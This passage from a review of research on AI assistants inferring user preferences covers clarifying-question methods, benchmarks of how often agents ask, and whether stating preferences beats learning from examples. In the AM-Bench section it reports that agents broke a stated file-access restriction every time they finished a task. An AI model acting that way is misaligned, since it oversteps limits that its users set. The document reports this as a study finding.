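The question that separates the features is more than nine times as informative, but whether it is worth asking depends on what the assistant has to do next. Suppose the assistant must send either a short summary without bullets or a long one with them. If it guesses, it has a 0.46 chance of giving the reader the feature they like. If it asks the separating question first, the chance rises to 0.81. The question is therefore worth asking if the effort of answering it is less than 0.35 of the benefit to the reader of getting the right summary. The other question would not help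 here, because either answer leaves the two preferences tied.

If the assistant can instead write a short summary with bullets, it will suit both tastes, and neither question is worth asking. Asking the separating question a second time also adds nothing by itself, because even the opposite answer would only bring the two preferences back to a tie.

### Interviews by a language model

Language models can ask questions in ordinary words, without a prepared list of features. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) introduced generative active task elicitation (GATE), in which a language model interviews someone and then uses the transcript to predict their decisions. They aimed to balance the person's effort against how closely the system's choices match the person's own.

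GPT-4 interviewed people for five minutes each on one of three subjects: which online articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. It either made up test cases for them to judge, asked yes-or-no questions, or asked open-ended ones. For comparison, other participants wrote a short paragraph about their preferences, and some labelled examples in the article task. The study had 388 participants, with 20 to 30 for each combination of subject and method.

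Participants then judged new cases, and the researchers measured how much probability GPT-4 had given to their answers. On a score that rewards learning quickly, the interviews beat the written paragraphs in seven of ten comparisons. Yes-or-no questions beat the paragraphs on all three subjects, though the study was too small to establish this for the moral questions. Participants generally found the interviews no more mentally demanding than writing a paragraph. The interviews also didn't appear to change people's preferences, since the people interviewed judged the new cases much as the paragraph writers did.

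GPT-4 was instructed to ask informative questions that were easy to answer, but it didn't calculate their information gain. Every interview had the same time limit, so the study compared ways of asking and didn't test when to stop.

### MAPLE: questions that people can answer

Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein (2025), in *MAPLE*, combine a language model with the Bayesian calculation. Their main example is a route planner that receives an instruction such as a request for a safe, scenic drive with no hurry. MAPLE represents a preference as a list of weights on named concepts, such as safety, speed and scenery, which a person can read and check. It works like this:

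1. A language model reads the instruction and proposes several lists of weights. Lists close to these proposals get a higher prior probability.
2. The system ranks pairs of routes by how uncertain the person's choice between them would be.
3. A language model goes through the top of the ranking and picks the first pair it expects the person to be able to compare, using their earlier comments about which questions were hard.
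4. The person chooses a route or skips the question. They can also explain their choice.
5. The system updates the probabilities using Bayes' rule and the Bradley–Terry formula, then returns to step 2.

Mahmud and colleagues tested MAPLE on routes through US road networks, using ten concepts, and on household tasks in a small simulated home, using five. They asked up to 30 questions, which a program answered in place of a person.

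The instruction helped most when there were few answers to learn from. In the simulated home, after five randomly chosen comparisons, MAPLE with a small Mistral model predicted 92% of new choices correctly, while a Bayesian method that used only the comparisons predicted 82%. On the routes, the gap began to narrow as the comparison-only method received more answers. A language model can also misread the instruction. With GPT-4o mini, MAPLE's plans for the simulated home were worse than those of the comparison-only method.

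Picking easier questions had a smaller effect. On the routes, the simulated person could answer 43% of the questions that the uncertainty ranking put first, and the language model's check in step 3 raised this to 58%. But the simulated person could answer about 64% of randomly chosen questions, so the check only partly fixed a problem that the ranking had created.

The ranking formula helps explain the problem. For each plausible list of weights, MAPLE calculates the chance that the person would pick the less likely of the two routes, then averages these chances. This favours pairs of routes that anyone would find nearly equal, which are also the hardest to choose between. It doesn't directly reward questions on which the plausible preferences disagree. The formula gives both of the questions about summaries a score of 0.15, although one is far more informative. Mahmud and colleagues note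 that MAPLE can use other scores. Expected information gain would distinguish these two questions.

### UserAlign: choosing among finished answers

Some tastes are easier to recognise than to describe. Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, presented at the NeurIPS conference, therefore ask people only to compare finished answers. Their method, UserAlign, has five steps:

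1. Generate a varied pool of answers to the request (20 texts or 40 images in the experiments).
2. Turn each answer into an embedding, and represent the person's taste as a list of weights on its numbers.
3. Find the answer that looks best so far. Then find the challenger that could beat it by the most under any weights not yet ruled out.
4. If even that challenger could not be better by more than a set margin, stop and give the person the current best answer.
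5. Otherwise, ask the person to compare the two. Rule out all weights that would have led to the opposite choice, and return to step 3.

Step 4 resembles the decision rule, with the margin as the improvement needed to justify a question. But Step 4 uses the largest possible improvement instead of the expected one, so an assistant following it may ask about a challenger that is very unlikely to win.

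Step 5 treats every choice as correct, which is why the method needs so few comparisons. If a reader picks the option that suits them 88% of the time, as in the summaries example, they have a 28% chance of making ten comparisons without a mistake. A mistake between two very different answers could rule out the reader's real taste, though one between similar answers may do little harm.

The researchers tested UserAlign with 960 people recruited online. Some followed their own taste and others played a character described to them. At the end, they compared the selected answer with the model's default answer. The next table shows how often the selected answer won with UserAlign and with a method that asked about random pairs.

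| Task and participants | Comparisons | Random pairs | UserAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, own taste | 5 | 73.3% | 79.2% |
| Food, own taste | 10 | 76.7% | 85.8% |
| Food, playing a character | 10 | 78.3% | 89.2% |
| Images, own taste | 10 | 78.3% | 79.8% |
| Images, own taste | 20 | 79.2% | 82.4% |
| Images, playing a character | 20 | 81.5% | 90.0% |

An answer picked at random from the pool won less than half the time, so asking clearly helped. Choosing the pairs carefully may also have helped people who followed their own taste, but with 120 sessions for each method, the leads over random pairs were small enough to be due to chance. The leads were larger when people played a character, perhaps because a short description is easier to apply consistently than one's own taste.

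These experiments fixed the number of comparisons, so they didn't test the stopping rule on people. A session took about seven and a half minutes on average, which is a long time to decide what to have for dinner. UserAlign also starts again with each request, so the comparisons a person makes for one meal don't save time on the next.

### CLIPR: asking about what the examples leave open

Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, describe a method whose answers carry over to later tasks. CLIPR starts with about ten examples of requests, each with several acceptable actions, but isn't told which action the user prefers. In one, the user wants a drink with a sandwich and could have iced green tea, water or hot coffee. CLIPR then works as follows:

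1. A language model looks for ways in which the actions differ, such as temperature, sweetness or healthiness, that the user hasn't yet said anything about.
2. If it judges that it knows enough, it goes to step 4.
3. Otherwise, it asks about one of these differences, adds the reply to the conversation and returns to step 1. It can ask up to ten questions.
4. It writes a numbered list of rules, such as always putting healthy food ahead of indulgent food.

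Starting from the examples keeps the questions relevant. If no request involves a choice between hot and cold drinks, the model doesn't need to ask about temperature. But the model determines when it has enough information without weighing the benefit of another question against the burden on the user.

Hyk and Saisubramanian compared CLIPR with GATE on three sets of household tasks, averaging over five models that included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

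| Task | No information about the user | GATE, 15 turns | CLIPR, up to 10 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen requests | 50% | 62% | 83% |
| Putting objects away | 27% | 31% | 42% |
| Fetching objects | 34% | 59% | 66% |

CLIPR did better with fewer questions. However, unlike GATE, it turns the replies into rules, and it also picks questions differently, so these figures don't show which change caused the improvement.

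A second version, Adaptive CLIPR, keeps checking how well the rules work. It considers asking another question when accuracy falls well below its past average, and adopts a revised rule only if accuracy on recent tasks doesn't fall. This raised accuracy by only one or two points. Adaptive CLIPR also needs to know whether its actions were right, and if the user has to tell it, counting only the questions understates the user's work.

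Thirty people aged 18 to 30 tried Adaptive CLIPR, GATE and CIPHER, which learns from edits. CLIPR and GATE could ask up to five questions. On kitchen tasks like the examples, CLIPR chose correctly 84% of the time, GATE 70% and CIPHER 61%. On unfamiliar tasks, the figures were 87%, 85% and 81%, so CLIPR had no clear lead over GATE. Participants rated CLIPR the least effortful and least frustrating, and nearly all agreed that its rules described their preferences accurately.

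### How often do assistants ask?

These systems ask because their designers built them to, but ordinary assistants often guess. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, questions with several possible meanings. When told to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. But even the models most likely to ask for clarification did so only about 5% of the time when they were just given the questions to answer.

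*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) found that more recent open models asked more often than those in Su and Cardie's study. The researchers removed the subject from 142 factual questions, so that one about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Five models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, asked for the missing information or declined to answer 34% of the time. When they answered, they were wrong 52% of the time, compared with 39% for the complete questions. This doesn't prove that newer models ask more, because these questions are harder to answer by guessing than Su and Cardie's. Both studies used factual questions, and a model may behave differently when the missing information is a user's preference.

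Evidence on agents, which carry out tasks using software tools, is closer to the problem of preferences. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports an experiment in which three models each made 100 attempts at incomplete office tasks and had a tool for questioning the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

Newer models don't ask consistently either. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) tested two versions of GPT-5.6, two of DeepSeek V4, and GLM-5.3 on 48 computer tasks with missing or ambiguous information. Each model ran in four harnesses, the programs that supply a model's context and run its tools. Agents asked in 8.5% to 10.7% of attempts with three of the harnesses and in 26.6% with the fourth. The harness affected the rate more than the model did, so developers may be able to change how often an assistant asks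 without retraining it.

Success also depended on what the instruction left out. When it left out the goal, agents succeeded in 12.5% of attempts. Huang and colleagues estimate that success would have risen to about 37% if the agents that asked had received full answers. When the instruction left out a restriction, such as a ban on opening certain files, agents finished the task 77.5% of the time but broke the restriction every time they finished. Answers to their questions would have raised success only from 0% to about 3%. An agent that can see a way to finish may have no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

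### Training models to ask

Telling a model to ask isn't enough, according to *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026). In its experiments, prompted models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. The paper instead uses reinforcement learning with two rewards. The first depends on how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer, a measure of information gain after the fact. The second rewards the model for asking when a request is ambiguous and answering when it isn't. The first reward requires a known correct answer, which is easier to supply for a factual question than for somebody's taste.

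Training can make a model ask considerably more often. In one test, the model trained in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions. It correctly judged whether to ask in 84% of cases across vague and clear instructions. This second figure is more informative, because a model that always asked would score 100% on the first.

In *Towards Proactive Personalization through Profile Customization for Individual Users in Dialogues*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model to check a stored profile before asking the user. If the profile contains the preference a request depends on, the model uses it, and otherwise it asks. On a test where the necessary preference was missing, accuracy rose from 34.7% to 68.4%. Remembering answers also makes asking less of a burden, because the user has to give each answer only once.

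A model that asks more questions may still ask unnecessary ones. *LHAW* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything, while Gemini models asked too little in 31% of theirs.

### People who can't say what they want, or are tired of being asked

One objection to asking is that people may not know the answer. In the email task run by Li, Tamkin and colleagues, one participant wrote that addresses should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". On average, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the paragraphs people wrote for that task than with no information. When people construct a preference as they answer, they may also answer differently another day.

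The decision rule accounts for this, since an unreliable answer is worth less. Suppose the reader's answer to the separating question matched their taste only 62% of the time instead of 88%. The expected information gain would drop from 0.43 bits to 0.04, and the expected improvement from 0.35 to 0.11. Many questions that look worthwhile would then not be worth asking.

Asking people to judge examples instead of describing their preferences can also help. Someone who gives the wrong general rule about email addresses may still judge a particular address correctly, and UserAlign's participants didn't have to put their tastes into words. But an assistant that assumes people answer reliably, as UserAlign does, will overestimate what it learns from those who don't.

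Each further question is more of a burden as the user tires, and it usually helps less. In software tasks with a simulated user, *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that performance often levelled off or declined as the number of questions grew. A simulated user doesn't get bored, so real people might start giving careless answers sooner.

When a wrong guess is easy to undo, an assistant can act on its guess and say what it assumed, which avoids interrupting the user. The models tested by Sadi and colleagues stated an assumption or mentioned that something was missing in only 27 of their 471 answers to incomplete questions. If the action can't be undone, as when "clean up my desktop" might mean deleting files, a question is worth asking even if the user finds it annoying.

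## Does stating the preference first work better than learning directly from the examples?

An assistant with examples of what someone wants can act on them directly or first write down the preference they imply. The direct comparisons so far have been close. On average, PROSE's descriptions guided writing less well than the samples they came from. Spec learning's prompts improved on the unmodified model about as often as DPO did. Sorensen and colleagues' value profiles kept most, but not all, of the useful information in people's ratings.

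To test whether stating the preference helps, researchers need to give the same model the same evidence, with and without a written preference, and score what it does. They also need a strong baseline that learns directly from the examples, because outperforming a model that merely copies them is only weak evidence that stating the preference works better.

### Methods that learn without a statement

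DITTO fine-tunes a model on a handful of demonstrations from one person. Like Zeng and colleagues' method, it has the model write its own answers to the same requests and treats each demonstration as better than those answers. But it trains the language model directly on these comparisons instead of training a separate reward model. It then repeats the process with the updated model.

This produces many training comparisons from very little evidence. If the model writes ten drafts for each of five emails by Priya, the garden organiser, DITTO has fifty comparisons. But every comparison teaches the model to write more like those five emails, which may differ from its drafts in ways that have nothing to do with her taste. The method also needs a separate round of training for each person.

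Few-shot preference optimisation (FSPO) avoids that by training one model to adapt to people it hasn't encountered. Each training example contains a few comparisons from one user and then a new request, and the model learns to favour the answer that this user preferred. The trained model can then adapt to a new user from the comparisons in its prompt, without further training. The basic version doesn't describe the user. The reported win rates are 87% with synthetic users and 70% with real people on open-ended questions, where 50% would mean no improvement. The 70% figure is the better guide to how well FSPO would work for people, and the gap is another reason to be wary of results from simulated users.

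Variational preference learning (VPL) represents each user as an embedding, a list of numbers usually written *z*. One network, the encoder, reads a user's comparisons and produces a range of plausible values for *z*. The range is wide if the comparisons say little about the user, much as a posterior is. A reward model then takes *z* as an extra input, so the same answer can score differently for different people:

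*P*(*a* over *b* | *z*) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−[*r*(*a*, *z*) − *r*(*b*, *z*)]))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a personal reward, *r*(*a*, *z*), in place of a shared one. Like a preference description, the list of numbers summarizes the user, but nobody can interpret it.

### A test in simulated homes

The most direct test of stating a preference is Preference-based Planning (PBP), Xu and colleagues' household benchmark, which covers 290 preferences. Each test case has three recorded episodes of a user's behaviour, followed by a vague instruction in a new scene. In one case, the user puts oranges, an apple, a banana and a strawberry on the bed, and other things elsewhere, such as a DVD on the table and a textbook on the bookshelf. The new task involves a grape, a pencil and a banana. The right plan puts only the fruit on the bed, but Llama 3 8B put the pencil there too.

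Xu and colleagues compared three conditions:

1. **From the demonstrations.** The model sees the episodes and the instruction and writes a plan. The prompt doesn't mention preferences.
2. **With a stated preference.** The model first names the preference that the episodes suggest. It then plans from that statement, without the episodes.
3. **With the true preference.** The researchers supply the correct preference, and the model only has to plan.

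The score is the number of actions that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the model's plan into the correct one. Correct plans averaged about 16 actions for preferences about where things go and 36 for preferences about the order of tasks. The main experiments left out the 75 preferences about fine details, such as how full to fill a cup. Some models received video of the episodes, while others received a text log of the actions and a description of the scene, so they didn't have to recognise what was happening.

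| Model | Evidence | Named the right preference | Error from demonstrations | Error with stated preference | Error with true preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Text | 85% | 14.00 | 7.45 | 4.96 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Text | 83% | 14.10 | 8.20 | 4.67 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Text | 84% | 14.63 | 7.21 | 5.18 |
| Llama 3 8B | Text | 70% | 23.26 | 17.56 | 13.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Video | 58% | 16.62 | 8.43 | 5.20 |
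| LLaVA-NeXT | Video | 31% | 25.35 | 21.24 | 11.10 |
| EILEV | Video | 36% | 22.99 | 22.96 | 18.88 |

Stating the preference first closed almost three-quarters of the gap between GPT-5.5's unaided score and its score when given the true preference. The recordings suggest how this happens. After watching someone wash fruit before cutting it, Gemini 3.1 Pro often planned the cutting but left out the washing. It was far more likely to include turning on the tap if it first wrote that the user goes to the sink before using the knife.

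EILEV, a small model built to learn from first-person video, gained nothing from stating the preference first. It identified the right preference only about a third of the time, and even being given the true preference improved its plans only modestly. LLaVA-NeXT identified slightly fewer preferences correctly but still gained about four actions, because it was much better at following a given preference.

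The scores are an imperfect measure of how well a plan suits the user. A rule-based program, not real users, generated the episodes from preferences the researchers listed. The benchmark also compares each plan with one correct sequence, so a plan can lose points for an unusual but harmless way of doing the job. Even with the true preference, GPT-5.5's plans differed from the correct sequence by almost ten actions on tasks about order, compared with 0.14 on tasks about where things go.

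### How much of the gain comes from the statement?

The prompt in the first condition didn't mention preferences, so the model may never have considered that the user had any. Xu and colleagues therefore also instructed two models to work out the preference silently and output only the plan.

| Condition | Llama 3 8B's error | Gemini 3.1 Pro's error |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of preferences | 23.26 | 16.62 |
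| Preference considered silently | 18.68 | 10.14 |
| Preference stated | 17.56 | 8.19 |

Considering the preference without stating it produced about 80% of the gain for Llama and 77% for Gemini. (Gemini's error with a stated preference is slightly lower here than in the main results.) For preferences about where things go, Llama did a little better without stating them. Most of the remaining advantage of stating the preference came from tasks about order, where it reduced Gemini's error from 15.73 to 12.10. Results varied by about three actions either way across three runs of each condition, so even this advantage is uncertain.

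In the silent condition, Gemini may still have written the preference down in hidden reasoning before it answered. If so, the test compared a hidden statement of the preference with a visible one, and a model without hidden reasoning might gain more from stating the preference. However, Llama 3 8B has no hidden reasoning, and it also got most of the benefit without stating the preference.

The conditions also differed in what the model knew. When the prompt asked for the user's preference, it included a list of all the possible preferences, and the model had to choose one. The prompt for planning from demonstrations had no such list. It isn't clear whether the silent condition included it.

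The list probably mattered, because models could often pick the right preference from it without seeing the user do anything. For preferences about where things go, GPT-5.5 picked the right one 82% of the time without demonstrations and 92% with them. Most of those preferences must have been easy to guess. Yet when GPT-5.5 had the demonstrations but not the list, its plans for these tasks were still off by about six actions. Xu and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to a failure to infer preferences from behaviour, but on these tasks some errors may have come from failing to identify which preferences were at issue.

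Tasks about order are better evidence that models learned from the user. GPT-5.5 named 19% of the preferences in these tasks correctly without demonstrations and 78% with them. Stating the preference also saved it more actions on these tasks, reducing its error from 21.92 to 12.48.

A real assistant has no list of 290 possible preferences that is sure to include the right one. Researchers writing such a list might not think of an unusual preference, such as putting fruit on the bed only when the grandchildren visit. An assistant that had to write the preference in its own words might get it wrong more often, and it would then plan from the wrong preference.

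The benchmark doesn't establish how much error a wrong statement adds, but its averages allow a rough estimate. On tasks about where things go, Gemini named the right preference 63% of the time. Its error averaged 0.16 actions with the true preference and 4.28 with its own statements. If its correct statements worked as well as the true preference, its wrong ones led to an average error of about 11 actions, which is worse than the 8.72 it averaged with no statement. But the cases where Gemini chose wrongly were probably harder in any condition. The same calculation for GPT-5.5 gives an error of about 30 actions per wrong statement, on plans that should have been around 16 actions long, so some of the error probably has another source.

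The advantage may also shrink as models improve. In an earlier set of results, GPT-5.2's error fell from 16.70 to 7.40 when it stated the preference, a gain of 9.3 actions. GPT-5.5 gained only 6.55, because it did better than GPT-5.2 from the demonstrations alone but no better with a stated preference. The gain shrank much less between DeepSeek's models, from 7.8 to 7.4. The earlier runs may have differed in other ways, and two pairs of models are too few to establish a trend. Still, an engineer who had an older model state the preference first should check whether this step still helps the current one.

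### What the change of room shows

Putting a preference into words should help an agent ignore irrelevant details, such as the wallpaper. Xu and colleagues tested for this effect by comparing new tasks that had the same room, objects and preference as the demonstrations to new tasks that shared only the preference. The figures below are for preferences about order.

| Model | Evidence | Right preference, same room | Right preference, new scene |
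|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Text | 87% | 78% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Text | 86% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Video | 68% | 52% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | Video | 33% | 25% |
| EILEV | Video | 38% | 33% |

They conclude that a preference stated in words transfers to new scenes, while imitation stays tied to the room where the model saw the behaviour. The experiment doesn't isolate that effect, because every model in it had to name the preference and none imitated the behaviour. The models differed in the evidence they received, and those that read a text log kept a larger share of their accuracy than those that watched video. A log that records only actions such as "place apple on bed" omits visual details of the room, such as the wallpaper.

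The main planning results come from new scenes, so they show that stating a preference can help in an unfamiliar scene. They don't show whether it helps more there than in a familiar one. Testing that would require measuring planning errors in both kinds of scene, with and without the statement. If putting a preference into words makes it less tied to the scene where it was learned, the statement should reduce errors more in new scenes.

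### Describing famous people

Tang and colleagues tested written descriptions in conversation. They used famous people because enough is publicly known about them to check a description. GPT-4 helped pick 50 people who differ on 11 subjects, such as diet and politics, and wrote questions for each person. Half were personal questions that the person might ask an assistant. The rest were divergent questions, which several people might ask but would want answered differently. Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, wrote varied answers, and GPT-4 picked the one it predicted the person would prefer. Human checkers agreed with GPT-4's choices 78% of the time, but the famous people themselves were not asked.

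To infer a persona, a model read four of the person's questions with the answers that person preferred, but not the person's name, and wrote two paragraphs on their background and preferences. Tang and colleagues compared these with reference descriptions that GPT-4 had written knowing who each person was. They scored the match with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words two texts share on a scale from 0 to 1.

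| Who inferred the persona | Overlap with the right person's reference | Overlap with a random person's reference |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4 | 0.29 | 0.26 |

So Zephyr's personas were hardly more like the right person than like anyone else, and GPT-4's were only slightly better. But word overlap is a crude test. The reference descriptions of two different people overlapped by 0.33, more than GPT-4's personas overlapped with the right reference. This is presumably because such descriptions share many words. An accurate and useful sentence about someone's diet could be added to a persona without changing its score much.

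A better test is whether the personas improved the answers. Tang and colleagues took one personal and one divergent question for each person, had the models answer with and without the persona GPT-4 had inferred, and used GPT-4 to judge which answer the person would prefer. Untuned Zephyr's answers with a persona beat its answers without one in only 45% of comparisons. With about 100 questions, that shortfall could be chance, but there was no sign of a benefit.

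They also trained a shared model with DPO on comparisons from many of the people, with a persona in front of each question, and tested it on people who weren't in the training data. This model's answers with a persona beat its answers without one 68% of the time, and beat untuned Zephyr's answers without one 64% of the time. The personas were already usable, but Zephyr needed training to use them. Developers train current models much more heavily to follow written instructions, so those models may need less of this training.

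This is good evidence that an inferred description can be better than no information. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4's descriptions fit real people, because GPT-4 also chose the preferred answers and judged the results. A persona that matched GPT-4's portrayal of Serena Williams would have done well even if it was inaccurate.

The written answers also don't show whether a persona works better than examples, because that test had no condition with raw examples. Tang and colleagues instead compared the two by checking whether the model gave a higher probability to the answer the person preferred than to the other one. When they used the shared model on new people, GPT-4's personas worked best, followed by Zephyr's and then raw examples. The personas averaged 209 and 264 words, against 536 for the examples. But each persona drew on four examples, while the examples condition used two, so some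 of the personas' lead may come from having twice as much evidence.

Stating a preference may help even when the model already has information about the person. On a subset of ten people, untuned Zephyr picked the preferred answer more often when given the reference description than when given the person's name, though giving the name worked slightly better than giving neither. A small model may have information about Bernie Sanders, for example, but not use it to answer a question about lunch.

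VPL, which represents each user as a list of numbers, did surprisingly well on personal questions but poorly on divergent ones. Tang and colleagues suggest that an embedding records what someone is concerned with better than their attitude toward it, so liking lamps and disliking lamps can produce nearly the same numbers. A short sentence stating the preference doesn't have this problem, because the model can read the word "don't". However, VPL's performance varied less across the 50 people than that of inferred personas.

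They also trained separate models for some of the people, without descriptions. Each model learned its own person's preferences far better than prompting did, but failed on other people's answers to divergent questions. Given a good description, the shared model did better than the personal models, even on people it had seen in training. But it had also learned from everyone's comparisons, while each personal model had learned from only one person's.

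### Choosing an answer and writing one

The comparison between personas and examples depends on the model's choice between two finished answers. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested whether doing well at such choices means that a system will also write what the person wants. They took several published methods for learning a reward model for each user, including VPL, and used the reward models to steer a language model as it wrote. At each step, the system considers the most likely next tokens and picks the one with the highest score:

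score = log(probability under the language model) + λ × reward

The parameter λ sets how much the personal reward counts. This avoids training a new language model for every user, so Rezk and colleagues consider it a realistic way to deploy such rewards.

They then used researchers' own paper titles as a record of what each user really wrote. In the ranking test, a reward model had to score the author's title above the title of a similar paper. In the writing test, the system wrote a title from an abstract, and ROUGE-1 measured how many words it shared with the author's title, on a scale from 0 to 100. These are some of the results with a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5.

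| Method | Picked the author's title | Word overlap of the written title |
|---|---|---|
| No information about the author | – | 45.5 |
| One reward model for everyone | 85% | 46.0 |
| LoRE, a personal mix of shared rewards | 66% | 46.0 |
| LoRE with a different training schedule | 85% | 41.1 |
| VPL | 44% | 37.6 |
| Eight random examples in the prompt | – | 47.4 |
| Eight examples from similar papers in the prompt | – | 48.9 |

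Across all the methods and four sizes of language model, ranking accuracy had a slightly negative correlation with the quality of the titles written. Two methods wrote equally good titles despite being almost 20 points apart at picking them, and title quality differed quite a lot between two methods that were equally good at picking. VPL's results varied widely between runs, so its average score is better evidence of how unreliable it was here than of how well it can work.

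A reward model's scores can also greatly overstate how much it improves the writing. The shared reward model rated the titles it had guided above titles written without guidance 99.9% of the time, but its guidance increased overlap with the authors' titles by only half a point. Using the same reward model to guide the writing and to judge it will tend to make the method look successful.

Some of the mismatch may come from the test. The rejected title belongs to another paper, so a model can often reject it by topic without knowing anything about the author. This would explain why a reward model that learned from everyone did so well. Word overlap also gives a low score to a good title that uses different words. The language models were small and old. Rezk and colleagues also tested only one way of steering them, which requires a reward model to score unfinished text. DITTO and FSPO train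 the language model itself, so they avoid this problem.

Even so, the results make it harder to rely on Tang and colleagues' ranking comparison, which measured how much probability a model gave to finished answers. Rezk and colleagues found that this measure, too, had almost no correlation with the quality of the titles, or a slightly negative one. Tang and colleagues also found that personas slightly improved untuned Zephyr's choices but didn't improve what it wrote. Personas could therefore work better than examples for picking answers but worse for writing them.

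Rezk and colleagues showed how well raw examples can work, though they did not test written descriptions. With the 7-billion-parameter model, examples in the prompt beat every reward-guided method, and they worked better when the system picked ones similar to the new task. The smallest model, at half a billion parameters, wrote worse titles with examples than without them. Learning from examples takes some ability, and EILEV's plans showed that following a stated preference does too.

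### When is a statement worth adding?

The household results suggest trying the simplest change first, which is to tell the model that the person has preferences and ask it to work them out before acting. That gave two quite different models most of the benefit. A written statement of the preference may add something for long tasks that follow a simple rule, such as doing the washing-up before starting to cook. Putting the rule at the top of the prompt helps because the model can otherwise miss it in three long recordings or stop following it by the thirtieth step.

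Examples are the safer choice for tastes that are easier to show than to describe. PROSE's trouble with tweets and screenplays is one case, and paper titles may be another. An author might favour titles with a joke, then a colon, then a plain account of the method. A model can copy that pattern more easily from eight titles than from the description "prefers playful but informative titles".

An assistant could keep both the stated preference and the examples in its prompt, so that the statement directs its attention and the examples supply the detail. PROSE worked best this way with all but the smallest model, and the longer prompt hardly matters when the examples are five short emails. In PBP, by contrast, a model could no longer see the demonstrations after stating the preference, which made the test cleaner but made every wrong statement harder to recover from.

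Developers can also train a model to write more useful descriptions. *POPI* (2025) trains models to summarise preferences and write personalised answers at the same time, so that the summaries get better at guiding the answers. It reports that the summaries also work with other language models, without changing those models' parameters. This is an advantage over DITTO and VPL even if the answers are no better. Priya could give a new assistant a paragraph about her emails, but DITTO's changes to one model's parameters would be of no use to another.

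So far, stating the preference usually works better than having the model plan without considering preferences at all, provided the model can infer the preference and follow it. There is much less evidence that it works better than making good use of the same examples. A convincing test would compare four conditions on one current model: the examples alone, the examples with a request to consider the preference silently, a description of the preference that the model writes from the examples, and the examples together with that description. The people who supplied the examples would then judge the results. PBP came close to three of those conditions, but it used a list of possible preferences instead of the model's own descriptions, and a program judged the results instead of people.

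## Does a written preference show what the system acts on?

A written preference could be worth having even if it didn't improve the system's behaviour, because people could read and correct it. Tang and colleagues chose written descriptions partly for this reason, which they call interpretability. The term covers several things a person might do with a description, most of which require more than clear writing.

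| What the person does | Example | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the preference | Priya, the garden organiser, finds "Joke about the work" in her file | Clear wording |
| Corrects it | She changes the line to "Don't joke about the work" | The system follows the new line |
| Finds the cause of a mistake | The next email contains a joke, so the fault isn't in the file | The file contains everything the system has inferred about jokes |
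| Removes it | She turns the file off to write a letter of condolence | The system keeps no other record of her habits |

Priya can see for herself whether the wording is clear. The other requirements hold only if the description is faithful, meaning that the system acts on it.

A written preference can help to separate a wrong inference from a bad plan, as Xu and colleagues' household tests show. Replacing GPT-5.5's own statement of the preference with the true one reduced the error in its plans by only about a third, so most of the error would remain even if it understood the user perfectly. For LLaVA-NeXT, the reduction was almost half. A model that goes straight from the recordings to a plan can't be tested this way, because it has no statement to replace.

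### Who makes this argument?

Tang and colleagues write that earlier work on social contracts, constitutions, character profiles and user values also argues that explicit inference is crucial for interpretable alignment. The works they cite put their inferences into words, but a work can do that without arguing that people should be able to inspect those inferences.

In Social Contract AI, the assistant writes its policy in plain English, but Fränken and colleagues give other reasons for the method in the main text: it would let researchers study which norms emerge in a group and whether they hold up in unfamiliar situations, and it might lead to more democratic principles for AI systems. Chen and colleagues presented IterAlign as a way to avoid the biases of whoever writes a constitution. Yuan and colleagues used character profiles to test how well models understand fiction, and Sun and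 colleagues used their profiles to predict people's replies to headlines. None of these experiments tested whether someone could correct a system by editing the text.

Others do make the argument, although Tang and colleagues' citations make it look more established than it was. Findeis and colleagues want principles that people can read and edit, so that developers can spot biases in their data and users can adjust a personal constitution. They also acknowledge that a constitution is a lossy summary of people's choices, and that its principles may be ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues object to methods that don't let users see what the system has learned, as do Klingefjord and colleagues.

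### Readable text that doesn't control behaviour

A written description can have no effect on what a system does. Tang and colleagues trained separate models for some of the famous people in their study, then gave each model an accurate description of somebody else. The descriptions didn't help the models with divergent questions, where people want different answers. If one of these models came with a profile that users could edit, their edits would probably change little, because the preferences are in the model's parameters.

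A system can also follow a description only in part. From a few questions written for Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a progressive American politician, GPT-4 inferred a user with "a progressive or liberal bias" who wanted to know why things happen as well as what happened. Tang and colleagues put this description before a question about successful strikes. Untuned Zephyr's answer had much the same slant as its answer without the description. The model they had trained to use personas opened with enthusiasm for workers' power, and later credited women and people of colour with leading most of the campaigns. The description was the same in both cases, so a reader couldn't have used it to predict which answer to expect.

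A description's influence can also fade. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) tested models after conversations of different lengths, including both interviews with the persona and ordinary requests for help. In long conversations, the models drifted from the written persona back towards their default behaviour. A profile that works for the first email of the day may therefore have less effect on the twentieth.

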